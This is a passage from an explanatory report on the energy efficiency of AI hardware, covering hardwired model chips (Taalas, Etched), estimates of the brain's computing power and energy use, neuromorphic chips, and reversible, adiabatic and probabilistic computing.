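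Every chip in such a set holds a different part of the model, so the factory needs a different metal pattern for each, whereas a GPU operator who needs 34 chips buys identical ones.

The connections between the chips need little bandwidth, because the parameters stay in place and only the results of each group of layers are sent between chips. Each result is 8,192 numbers at 16 bits, or 16 kilobytes. At 12,000 tokens per second, that comes to 200 megabytes per second, which an ordinary PCI Express slot handles easily. Delay is a harder problem, because at that speed a token has 83 microseconds to pass through all the chips. With 30 chips, each has less than 3 microseconds to do its calculations and send the result on.

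Taalas has quoted a speed of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 running on 30 chips. Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports this as something the company had already done, but The Weekly Kaitchup labels it a simulation, which is almost certainly correct. Thirty HC1 chips hold 240 billion parameters, only about a third of the model, so the figure assumes a denser chip that Taalas had not yet released. In the same month, The Next Platform described running a model across several cards as a feature for later in the year.

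DeepSeek R1 is also poorly suited to hardwiring because its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A hardwired version would need separate circuits for every expert, and about 95 per cent of them would be idle at each step. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* reports that the commentator Yao Jinxin takes the opposite view and suggests hardwiring the experts specifically. That could make sense if mask ROM is as dense as Taalas claims, since the experts have to be stored somewhere anyway.

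### Savings against obsolescence

A hardwired chip has to earn back its cost before people stop wanting its model. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The foundry can presumably make wafers in advance up to those layers, which would help explain how Taalas turns a new model into working cards in two months.

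Suppose that putting one model into silicon costs F, that each card saves S per month compared with a GPU, and that the model is obsolete L months after its release. Manufacturing takes the first two months, so the number of cards needed to break even is

N = F / (S × (L − 2))

Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, including designing everything that later models can reuse. Paresh Kharya, its head of products, said that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that implies an F of $5 million.

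S depends on what counts as a saving. Compared with the busy H200, the HC1 saves 24 millijoules per token. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is about 410 watts, or $30 of electricity a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The saving is larger if it is based on total cost per token. The Weekly Kaitchup puts the HC1 at 0.75 cents per million tokens, and AI Central's *Hardwired* gives roughly 2 cents for Blackwell on comparable models. A card that is always busy produces 45 billion tokens a month, so a difference of 1.25 cents per million tokens saves about $560 a month.

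| Months until the model is obsolete | Cards needed, electricity only | Cards needed, total cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42,000 | 2,200 |
| 12 | 17,000 | 890 |
| 24 | 7,600 | 410 |

With an F of $30 million, every number would be six times as high.

An HC1 card would save $300 worth of electricity over ten months of use, which might not cover the price of the card, and compared with Rubin it could save nothing. The case for the HC1 therefore depends on cheaper hardware, since it needs no stacked memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. The total-cost column is optimistic for short lifetimes. At 0.75 cents per million tokens, a card brings in about $335 a month, and if it is scrapped after four months, it has to earn back its whole price in that time, while a GPU can go on to run the next model.

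The operator also has to keep the cards busy. To break even in a year, 890 of them would have to generate 40 trillion tokens a month, all from one small model. If each card ran at half that load, the operator would need twice as many. Customers who pay extra for speed would change the result much more than cheaper electricity would. Possible markets include reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, and voice assistants.

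How long a model stays useful is the most uncertain quantity in the formula. AI Central argues that although new models appear constantly, businesses keep using a model for months or years once they have tested it. The Next Platform adds that users complained when OpenAI moved them from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The HC1 itself is weaker support for this argument, because Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when the chip appeared, though some of that delay was the one-time work of designing the platform. The two-month turnaround is also Taalas's own figure, and the company has yet to demonstrate it in volume production.

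GPU makers will also keep improving their chips during the model's life. Taalas has already taken most of the one-off gain from specialisation, so further improvements in its chips will depend more on better transistors, as they did for Bitcoin mining chips.

### Fixing the architecture but not the parameters

In 2024 the American company Etched announced Sohu, a chip less specialized than the HC1. It would run only transformers but would load their parameters from memory, so owners could change models. Etched warned that the chip would be useless if another architecture replaced the transformer. In its announcement, the company also endorsed the idea of the hardware lottery and predicted that chips like Sohu would make transformers even harder to displace.

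Etched's argument for Sohu was about chip area. It estimated that a multiply-and-add circuit takes 10,000 transistors and that the H100's matrix units contain about 270,000 such circuits. That makes 2.7 billion transistors, or 3.3 per cent of the chip's 80 billion, and Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability. But much of the rest is on-chip memory and wiring, which a transformer chip also needs. The potential energy saving is also small, at most 16 per cent, which is Dally's figure for instruction overhead in a GPU's matrix instructions.

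Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s. The test case had 2,048 prompt tokens for every 128 output tokens. If all 500,000 were output tokens, each chip would need about 75 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so the figure must include prompt tokens. Even then, each Sohu would have to sustain more than four times that peak.

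In June, Etched (2026) announced that it had a working chip, made on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. The company was testing its first rack-sized system with customers and, according to ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса*, planned to start shipping racks that summer. The announcement gives no measured speed to compare with the 500,000 tokens. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, reports that the memory maker SK Hynix invested in Etched at a valuation of $10.3 billion.

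The finished system seems to be more flexible than the original plan. Etched lists Mamba among the models it runs, a state-space model and so one of the alternatives to transformers that were supposed to make the chip useless. ServerNews reports that the chip runs at half the voltage of typical accelerators, which would cut the energy of each switch to about a quarter. This is one of the chip's main selling points, but it isn't specific to transformers, and a maker of general accelerators could attempt the same thing.

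### AMD's purchase

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. It did not publish the price, but *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports a price of up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, the family that includes the MI355X.

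Jon Peddie Research expects AMD to keep using GPUs for work that needs flexibility and to move models, or parts of models, that are stable and heavily used onto hardwired circuits. Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form and thinks AMD mainly wanted the two-month design process. It suggests that AMD could use that process to build a hardwired section into a GPU for a particular customer.

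Taalas intended the HC2 to correct the HC1's main weaknesses by using standard 4-bit numbers and more than doubling the capacity. In February, it planned to run a leading language model on a set of HC2 chips by winter. According to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), AMD gave no timetable for the first products when it completed the purchase.

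## The human brain as a computer on 20 watts

Taalas placed each parameter of a language model next to the circuit that uses it, and gave up the ability to change the parameters. The human brain also keeps its parameters where it uses them, but they change as it learns. The brain is mostly water, fat and protein and runs on about 20 watts, so it is evidence of what a computer can do without silicon.

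### The energy of one synaptic event

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) reports that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of brain scans in which active tasks took only 5 per cent more energy than rest, or about one extra watt. Estimates of the brain's efficiency usually count its full 20 watts. Counting only the extra watt would make the brain look 20 times as efficient, while counting the whole body's 100 watts would make it look a fifth as efficient. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that figures per joule are comparable only if the boundary around each machine is the same.

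A neuron, or nerve cell, pumps charged atoms (ions) through its membrane until its inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When enough input arrives, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a voltage pulse called a spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving neuron and shifts its voltage. The strength of the synapse sets the size of the shift, much as a parameter multiplies an input in an artificial network. Pumps fuelled by a molecule called ATP then move the ions back.

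Most of the brain's energy goes into this cycle. *Synapses* reviews an early energy budget for rat cortex that assigned 47 per cent to spikes and 34 per cent to currents in the receiving neurons. Researchers later lowered the share for spikes because the original estimate relied on squid axons, which let more ions leak through than mammalian axons do.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that its neurons average 0.7 spikes per second. This gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. If these events use all 20 watts, each takes 29 to 290 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

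Metabolic measurements point to the lower end. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) gives 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second for each synapse in primate cortex. Each molecule releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a synapse with 0.7 events per second uses 18 to 32 femtojoules per event.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A single ATP molecule releases about 27 times that much. A synaptic event uses 10 million to 100 million times the limit, based on the estimate from total power. But a synaptic event does more than erase a bit, so this ratio alone does not show how much energy the brain wastes.

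### How many operations per second?

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares four methods of estimating this. Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after talking with more than 30 experts.

The mechanistic method estimates how much computation a computer would need to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do the same tasks. For example, if 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

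The functional method estimates the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, then scales up to the whole brain. *Brain limits* uses the retina, which has about a million output fibres. Imitating each fibre's output takes roughly 100 additions, 100 times a second, or 10¹⁰ additions per second in total. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

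The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit. Twenty watts is enough for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain performs the equivalent of at most 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel expects the true figure to be much lower, because most of the entropy the brain creates comes from processes unrelated to computing, such as cell maintenance. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thinks that evolution has probably optimised the brain's energy use heavily, but that researchers know too little about how the brain computes even to state the problem precisely.

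The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The next table compares the low, middle and high mechanistic estimates, each divided by 20 watts, with NVIDIA's Rubin at its rated peak.

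| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Relative to Rubin, 4-bit | Relative to Rubin, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 | 29 |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 330 | 2,900 |

The brain is thus between 30 times less efficient than Rubin and nearly 3,000 times more efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware, but its range for the brain, 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, omits the lower half of Carlsmith's. Counting each synaptic event as one multiplication and one addition gives 7 × 10¹² to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a range that includes Rubin's 4-bit figure of 1.5 × 10¹³.

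A higher estimate of the brain's operations can put its energy use close to the Landauer limit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. The paper attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, which is only 1.26 times the limit. With 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and 8 bits erased per event, the same 3 watts would be about 180,000 times the limit.

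All these figures measure the brain by the work a computer would have to do to replace it. The comparison favours the computer when the brain has to do the computer's work instead. A person who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers uses 1,200 joules of brain energy, about 10¹⁴ times what AMD's MI355X needs for a 32-bit multiplication.

Comparing the energy that people and language models use per word avoids having to define an operation. People speak about 200 words per minute, which Olin-Ammentorp converts to 6 joules per word at the brain's 20 watts. An H200 running Llama 3.1 8B for one user takes about 3 joules per token, and a word is roughly two tokens, so it also uses about 6 joules per word. With many users, the figure falls to about 0.07 joules. Olin-Ammentorp also tested 12 language models on recent NVIDIA chips and found that they used less energy per word than people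 do. A speaker's brain also handles sight, balance and breathing on the same 20 watts, and a small model's words may be worth less. Still, we can no longer assume that language models use more energy than a brain for the same amount of text.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a machine of its size. If so, AI hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve. According to a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell was disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had put the gap at a factor of about a million.

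The limit of *kT* ln 2 applies only to infinitely slow or extremely unreliable switches, so Cannell measures the brain against the energy that reliable ones need, which is up to about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use at least that much energy to pass on a bit. This gives around 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. At 10 bits per second on each of the brain's fibres, the wiring needs about 1 watt.

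Cannell then treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by a quantity of charge instead of a row of bits. If N charge carriers cross on average, the count varies at random by about √N. Telling apart 256 levels, the equivalent of 8 bits, therefore takes about 256², or 65,536, carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, one synaptic event needs 1.6 femtojoules, and all the synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt. The total minimum is 1.1 to 2 watts. He takes the brain's power budget as 10 watts, which is 5 to 9 times that minimum.

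In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, one commenter objected that every spike at a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must pump back irreversibly. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many carriers because it stores a parameter, multiplies by it and updates it. This reply depends heavily on the assumption that synapses have 8 bits of precision. Each bit removed cuts the number of carriers to a quarter, so at 5 bits the minimum for the synapses would be 64 times lower. Measurements of synapse size suggest about 5 bits. Cannell cites these measurements, but argues that learning needs more precision than using what has been learned, and that the most precise synapses dominate the total.

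Cannell's wire model is weaker. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that electrons do not pass a signal from one tile to the next, and that a chip's wires lose energy mainly because the chip charges and discharges their capacitance. One commenter estimated the capacitance at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. Cannell answered that his tiles imply the same value and that the match was unlikely to be a coincidence. But capacitance depends on a wire's shape and insulation, and it doesn't set a minimum energy, because the energy also falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts, a millimetre of such wire stores 0.65 femtojoules, about a fifteenth of Cannell's figure for that voltage. This is still about 160,000 *kT*, so random thermal motion would not obscure the signal.

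Another commenter offered Ethernet as a counterexample. A 100-metre copper link that carries 10 billion bits per second each way uses 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The cable is far too thick for a brain or a chip, but it shows that the supposed minimum doesn't apply to all wires.

Cannell's argument also applies only to machines that throw away their signal energy. A commenter noted that a bit can hold much more energy than the machine loses when erasing it, and the experiments on single bits support this. Cannell accepts that reversible machines could in principle beat his limit, but thinks they would be too large, slow and sensitive to noise to be practical.

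The objections leave a narrower version of Cannell's claim, that the brain uses energy efficiently for a slow, irreversible machine that does analogue arithmetic at fairly high precision. It is still unclear whether thinking requires that arithmetic. One commenter said Cannell was in effect asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain. Others doubted that energy matters much here. A machine that drew 1,000 times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

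### Communication or computation?

Two recent papers seem to disagree about where the brain's energy goes. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) divide energy use between computation and communication, and attribute nearly all of it to communication. Lee and Bruck write that most of the brain's energy fuels computing, whereas data movement dominates energy use in conventional computers.

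Levy and Calvert count only the combining of inputs inside a neuron as computation. They regard each neuron as estimating something from its inputs and encoding the result in the time between its spikes. They count sending those spikes and releasing neurotransmitter as communication. A preprint of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for communication. That ratio of 35 is not very firm, since it was only a little over 20 in an earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020). But under these definitions, no plausible revision of the estimates would make computation use more energy than communication.

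Lee and Bruck assume the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts, which works out to 0.02 femtojoules per operation. From this they infer a low value for their "disjunction constant", G_d, the energy to move one bit one metre divided by the energy of one operation. But they did not measure how the brain divides its energy, and a small total per operation does not show how much of it went into moving bits. Their assumed rate is also 1,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate.

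The constant G_d is more useful for chips, where Lee and Bruck calculate it from the energy of a memory read instead of the energy of moving a bit one metre. Reading a 64-bit word from main memory takes 1,300 picojoules and a 32-bit operation takes 1.31 picojoules, so G_d is about 992. For faster kinds of memory, it is 190 to 366. They conclude that computation should move to where large and often-used data is stored, which is the idea behind the phrase "data gravity".

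A GPU moves data largely to fetch parameters, which the brain already avoids by keeping its parameters in the synapses. Only spikes travel, and each spike reaches every synapse on its axon, typically thousands. The brain can therefore avoid most of a GPU's data traffic and still spend most of its signalling energy on communication. Lee and Bruck are right about the advantage of this layout, but the evidence does not support their statement about the energy split.

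### A slow machine that learns

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 100 metres per second. Both figures are around a million times lower than their equivalents in a chip. Cannell calculates that running the same brain at a gigahertz would take 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts. The brain makes up for its slowness by having every synapse work at once. Recognising an object takes a tenth of a second to a second, which is enough time for only about ten to a hundred sequential steps. An algorithm that needs 1,000 sequential steps would therefore be too slow for the brain, even if it used far fewer operations and worked well on a chip.

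The brain's long-range wiring changes slowly, but its connection strengths can change within seconds. Its basic circuits are also general. Cannell points out that areas of cortex that normally handle vision can learn to process sound if they receive auditory signals instead. The brain is much more flexible than the HC1, whose main parameters never change, but it cannot load a new skill the way a GPU loads a new model.

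Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. Holding the lower amount would take about 200 Rubin GPUs, which draw some 470 kilowatts at full power. Because a brain fetches no parameters, it is efficient with a single user, whereas a GPU needs many. Learning also takes little energy. Twenty-five years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, use about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters.

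### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy parts of this design. They keep parameters close to the circuits that use them, and many transmit data only when an artificial neuron produces a spike. In a digital chip such as Intel's Loihi 2, a neuron adds up incoming spikes, each weighted by a stored parameter, and sends a spike when the sum passes a threshold. A neuron that receives no spikes causes almost no switching.

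Katti and colleagues list the peak efficiency of several such chips. Their figure for NVIDIA's H100 is a sparse rate, so the table uses the dense 8-bit rate for both GPUs.

| Chip | Power (watts) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 2.3 | 15 × 10¹² |
| SpiNNaker2 | 0.7 | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| IBM HERMES (analogue) | 6.5 | 2.5 to 9.8 × 10¹² |
| IBM TrueNorth | 0.065 | 0.4 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
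| NVIDIA Rubin | 2,300 | 7.6 × 10¹² |

The operations are not identical, so small differences in efficiency mean little. Loihi 2 was about five times as efficient as the H100, but Rubin has closed much of that gap at 8 bits and matches Loihi 2 at 4 bits. TrueNorth's operations are synaptic events, and the brain performs 9 to 90 times as many of them per joule.

The main benefit of a spiking chip, which peak rates don't measure, is that it does little work when its input barely changes. This suits small battery-powered machines that must react immediately. Researchers have used Intel's Loihi to control an insect-sized drone from its camera, and a SpiNNaker system to recognise routes through vegetation with a method based on how ants navigate.

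Large language models are a poor fit for neuromorphic chips. A TrueNorth chip has 256 million synapses, so it would take more than 30 chips to hold a model with 8 billion parameters, at lower precision than the model normally uses. Katti and colleagues add that neuromorphic systems lack the software and batching that data centres rely on, and that spiking networks remain hard to train. Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip, but most neuromorphic processors run networks that engineers first trained on GPUs.

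## Reversible chips and chips that compute with noise

Digital neuromorphic chips switch less often than GPUs, but they still turn the energy of each switch into heat, and they use enough energy per switch to get the same result every time. The CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated assumes that chips do both. Reversible chips return most of the switching energy to the power supply. Noise-based chips use so little energy per switch that bits flip at random, and they compute with that randomness.

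### Bennett's way around erasure

In 1961 Landauer thought that a computer could avoid erasing anything only by storing every intermediate result, which would merely postpone the erasure until its memory was full. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to avoid this erasure. In his method, the computer runs the program forwards and records everything it would normally overwrite. It then copies the answer into blank memory, a step with no minimum heat, and runs the program backwards. Each backward step uses the record to undo one forward step and clears that part of the record. At the end, the memory holds only the input and the answer.

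Toffoli gates can implement any logic circuit without erasing information. Each gate takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it erases nothing, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no minimum energy for it. The third bit ends as the AND of the other two if it starts at 0, and as their NAND if it starts at 1.

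Suppose a circuit must check whether three bits, x, y and z, are all 1. It has a scratch bit s and an answer bit r, which both start at 0.

| Step | x, y, z | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on x, y and s | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on s, z and r | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toffoli gate on x, y and s again | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary circuit would use two AND gates but leave an intermediate result that must be erased, whereas the reversible circuit uses three gates and returns its scratch bit to blank. The second gate writes the answer directly into r, so the circuit needs no separate copying step.

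Bennett's method takes about twice as long as the original program, plus the time to copy the answer. Memory is the bigger problem, because the record grows with every step. A processor that overwrites a 64-bit number a billion times a second would add 8 gigabytes to the record every second.

In 1989 Bennett published a version that uses less memory but takes more time. The computer runs the first half of the program and saves its state, runs the second half from there, then runs the first half backwards to clear the saved state. It splits each half the same way, down to short segments. Doubling the program's length therefore triples the work but adds only one saved state. A program of 1,024 segments takes 59,049 segment runs and at most 11 saved states at once. Dividing the program into more than two parts at each level reduces the extra time but requires more memory.

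### Charging a wire slowly

Avoiding erasure does not by itself save much energy in a CMOS chip, because nearly all the heat comes from charging and discharging wires. A wire of capacitance C starts at 0 volts, so charging it from a fixed supply voltage V moves charge across a large voltage difference and loses ½CV² as heat, however good the transistor is.

Adiabatic charging avoids this by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage stays close behind. If the ramp takes time T, the current is CV/T. A current I through a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, so the whole ramp loses

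E = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Doubling the ramp time halves the loss. Lowering the supply voltage just as slowly afterwards returns the charge to the supply, with the same small loss.

Leakage limits the savings from a slower ramp, because transistors leak for as long as the ramp lasts. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) adds a leakage term proportional to T and a fixed term for imperfect circuits. The next table applies the first two terms to the one-millimetre wire from the discussion of switching energy. The wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads and charges to 0.7 volts, and the table assumes a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a leakage of 10 nanoamperes. An abrupt switch would lose 49 femtojoules.

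| Ramp time | Charging loss | Leakage loss | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ns | 9.8 fJ | 0.01 fJ | 9.8 fJ | 5-fold |
| 10 ns | 2.0 fJ | 0.07 fJ | 2.0 fJ | 24-fold |
| 53 ns | 0.37 fJ | 0.37 fJ | 0.74 fJ | 66-fold |
| 200 ns | 0.10 fJ | 1.4 fJ | 1.5 fJ | 33-fold |
| 1,000 ns | 0.02 fJ | 7.0 fJ | 7.0 fJ | 7-fold |

The best ramp takes 53 nanoseconds, or about 127 cycles of Rubin's 2.4-gigahertz clock. If transistors leaked a hundredth as much, the maximum saving would rise only tenfold, to 660-fold, and the best ramp would take ten times as long. This is why Thornton insists that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit is meaningless without the speed at which the circuit ran when it was measured.

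Adiabatic charging also explains why reversible logic matters even for chips that operate far above the Landauer limit. To recover the charge on a wire, a circuit needs a conducting path back to the supply, and it can open the right path only if it still has the information that determined the wire's value. If it has already discarded that information, it has to dump the charge. Thornton points out that erasing a bit then dissipates the full switching energy, about a million times *kT* ln 2.

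Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) applied Bennett's procedure directly to the wires of a chip, an approach called Bennett clocking. Layers of gates charge one after another, hold their values until the answer is ready, then discharge in reverse order. The gates need only minor changes. In a deliberately pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, Bennett clocking reduced switching energy about tenfold. But a layer cannot start on new data until the charging has reached the last layer and the discharging has come back.

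### Vaire's test chip

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended reversible logic to save energy in chips. According to *Kinetic Inductors*, about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic CMOS test chips, mostly with energy-recycling coils outside the chip. Vaire Computing, founded in London in 2021, put the recycling circuit on the chip itself.

Michael Frank, a senior scientist at Vaire who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, argues that ordinary chips waste energy by using it only once. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, he says the energy in Vaire's chip sloshes back and forth, which the magazine compares to the swing of a pendulum. Frank says reversible logic and a pendulum-like power supply must work together, because neither can reuse a meaningful amount of energy alone.

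In Vaire's test chip, Ice River, a resonator (a circuit in which energy oscillates) supplies the logic with a voltage that ramps up, stays level and ramps down again. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy it loses. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a chip with a factor of R recovers a fraction 1 − 1/R of the energy it uses.

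Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results of Vaire's 2025 tests at 500 megahertz on a chip made with a 22-nanometre process.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Share of energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Simulation | 2 | 50% |

Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that initial tests of its chip components showed the technology could halve the electricity many computations need. The saving in the capacitors was fairly close to half, but they do no computing.

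Science News reports that Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. This is the adder's result stated differently, and the regular chip was probably not a well-designed commercial one. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the comparison as being between the resonator and a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly.

Adiabatic logic charges every node in every cycle, even if its value has not changed, whereas an ordinary chip uses switching energy only on nodes that change. If a tenth of the nodes change in a typical cycle, an adiabatic version with the same capacitance needs a recovery factor of about 10 to match the ordinary chip's energy use. In busy arithmetic circuits, where perhaps half the nodes change, it needs a factor of about 2. Ice River's adder falls short of both. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer,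 told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. She said that Vaire's second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area.

No measurements from that second chip seem to be public yet. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still said that Vaire had made a promising component, but that further demonstrators had to follow. Vaire planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples.

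### The 4,000-fold target

Vaire's long-term goal is a chip 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and Fanatical Futurist (2025) puts that goal 10 to 15 years away. If the whole gain came from recovering energy, the chip would have to recover 99.975 per cent of the energy it uses in each cycle.

Leakage and speed make this difficult. For the one-millimetre wire, a 4,000-fold saving would require about 3,700 times less leakage and a ramp of 3.2 microseconds. Short wires are easier. A circuit whose resistance times capacitance is a hundredth as large could use a ramp of 32 nanoseconds, though that would still limit it to about 15 million cycles per second.

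The power supply may be harder to improve than the logic. *Kinetic Inductors* observes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into the ordinary chip it replaces, and that the saving appears only in the power the recycling supply draws from the mains. Suppose the logic returns 99 per cent of its energy, but the supply loses 10 per cent of the returned energy. The system then loses about 11 per cent in each cycle, so its recovery factor is only about 9. Thornton's energy model counts the energy the logic draws from the ramped supply but leaves out the circuits that generate and distribute it, so its results do not show how much energy the whole system would save.

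Because reversible chips run more slowly, the same work requires more of them. Vaire still considers AI a good market because AI computations divide into parallel parts, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Many slow reversible chips can therefore do the work of a few fast ones while losing less energy. Chips that give off less heat can also sit closer together. However, Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the extra chips raise the cost. Using many slow chips helps less when a model generates text for one user, because the model's layers have to run in order.

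Estimates of the extra area differ. Vaire expects to need slightly more silicon, but Thornton says that most adiabatic designs roughly double the number of transistors and wires, because each signal travels as a pair of opposite values. Storing Bennett's record takes still more transistors, unless the chip clears its intermediate results quickly.

Flexibility is less of a problem. Vaire intends to build reversibility into the hardware and keep the chip's interface conventional, so that existing compilers and operating systems can use it. A model trained on GPUs would run without redesign. Thornton doubts that general processors are the best use for the technology. He expects it to suit repetitive work, such as table lookups and the arithmetic in an accelerator, with ordinary logic controlling the process. Design tools are scarce, and Vaire's engineers laid out part of Ice River by hand. *RENESIS*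 is a free tool that converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible, adiabatic one and checks that the two are equivalent.

### Bits that flip at random

An ordinary chip needs a lot of arithmetic to simulate randomness. To set one bit to 1 with a probability of 73 per cent, it generates a random number and compares it with 0.73, and it usually has to calculate the 0.73 first. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, does this directly with a small circuit whose output keeps flipping because of thermal noise. An input voltage controls the fraction of time the output is 1.

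Connected p-bits can represent a joint probability distribution. Each p-bit has the value +1 or −1. Its input h is a fixed bias plus the values of its neighbours, each multiplied by an adjustable coupling, and the p-bit becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). If two p-bits have no bias and a coupling of 0.55, each takes the other's current value 75 per cent of the time. The pair is then in each of the two matching states 37.5 per cent of the time and in each of the two opposite states 12.5 per cent of the time. Reading the pair at well-separated moments gives random samples from this distribution.

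This procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and it works the same way for thousands of p-bits, provided connected ones do not update at the same moment. The biases and couplings define the energy of each state, and the network settles into a distribution in which each additional unit of energy makes a state *e* times less likely. Training adjusts the couplings until likely states resemble the training data, such as images of digits. The trained network can then produce new examples by running.

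P-bits can also do the arithmetic of an ordinary neural network. A p-bit multiplies its inputs by the couplings and adds the results to get h. Its average output over time is tanh(h), a smooth curve from −1 to +1 of the kind that many neural networks use. But the average converges slowly, because each additional bit of precision takes four times as many samples. The typical error can be as large as 0.18 after 32 samples, and reducing it to 1/256 takes up to 65,536 samples. Cannell's synapses need so many charge carriers because of the same square rule.

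### Extropic's Z1

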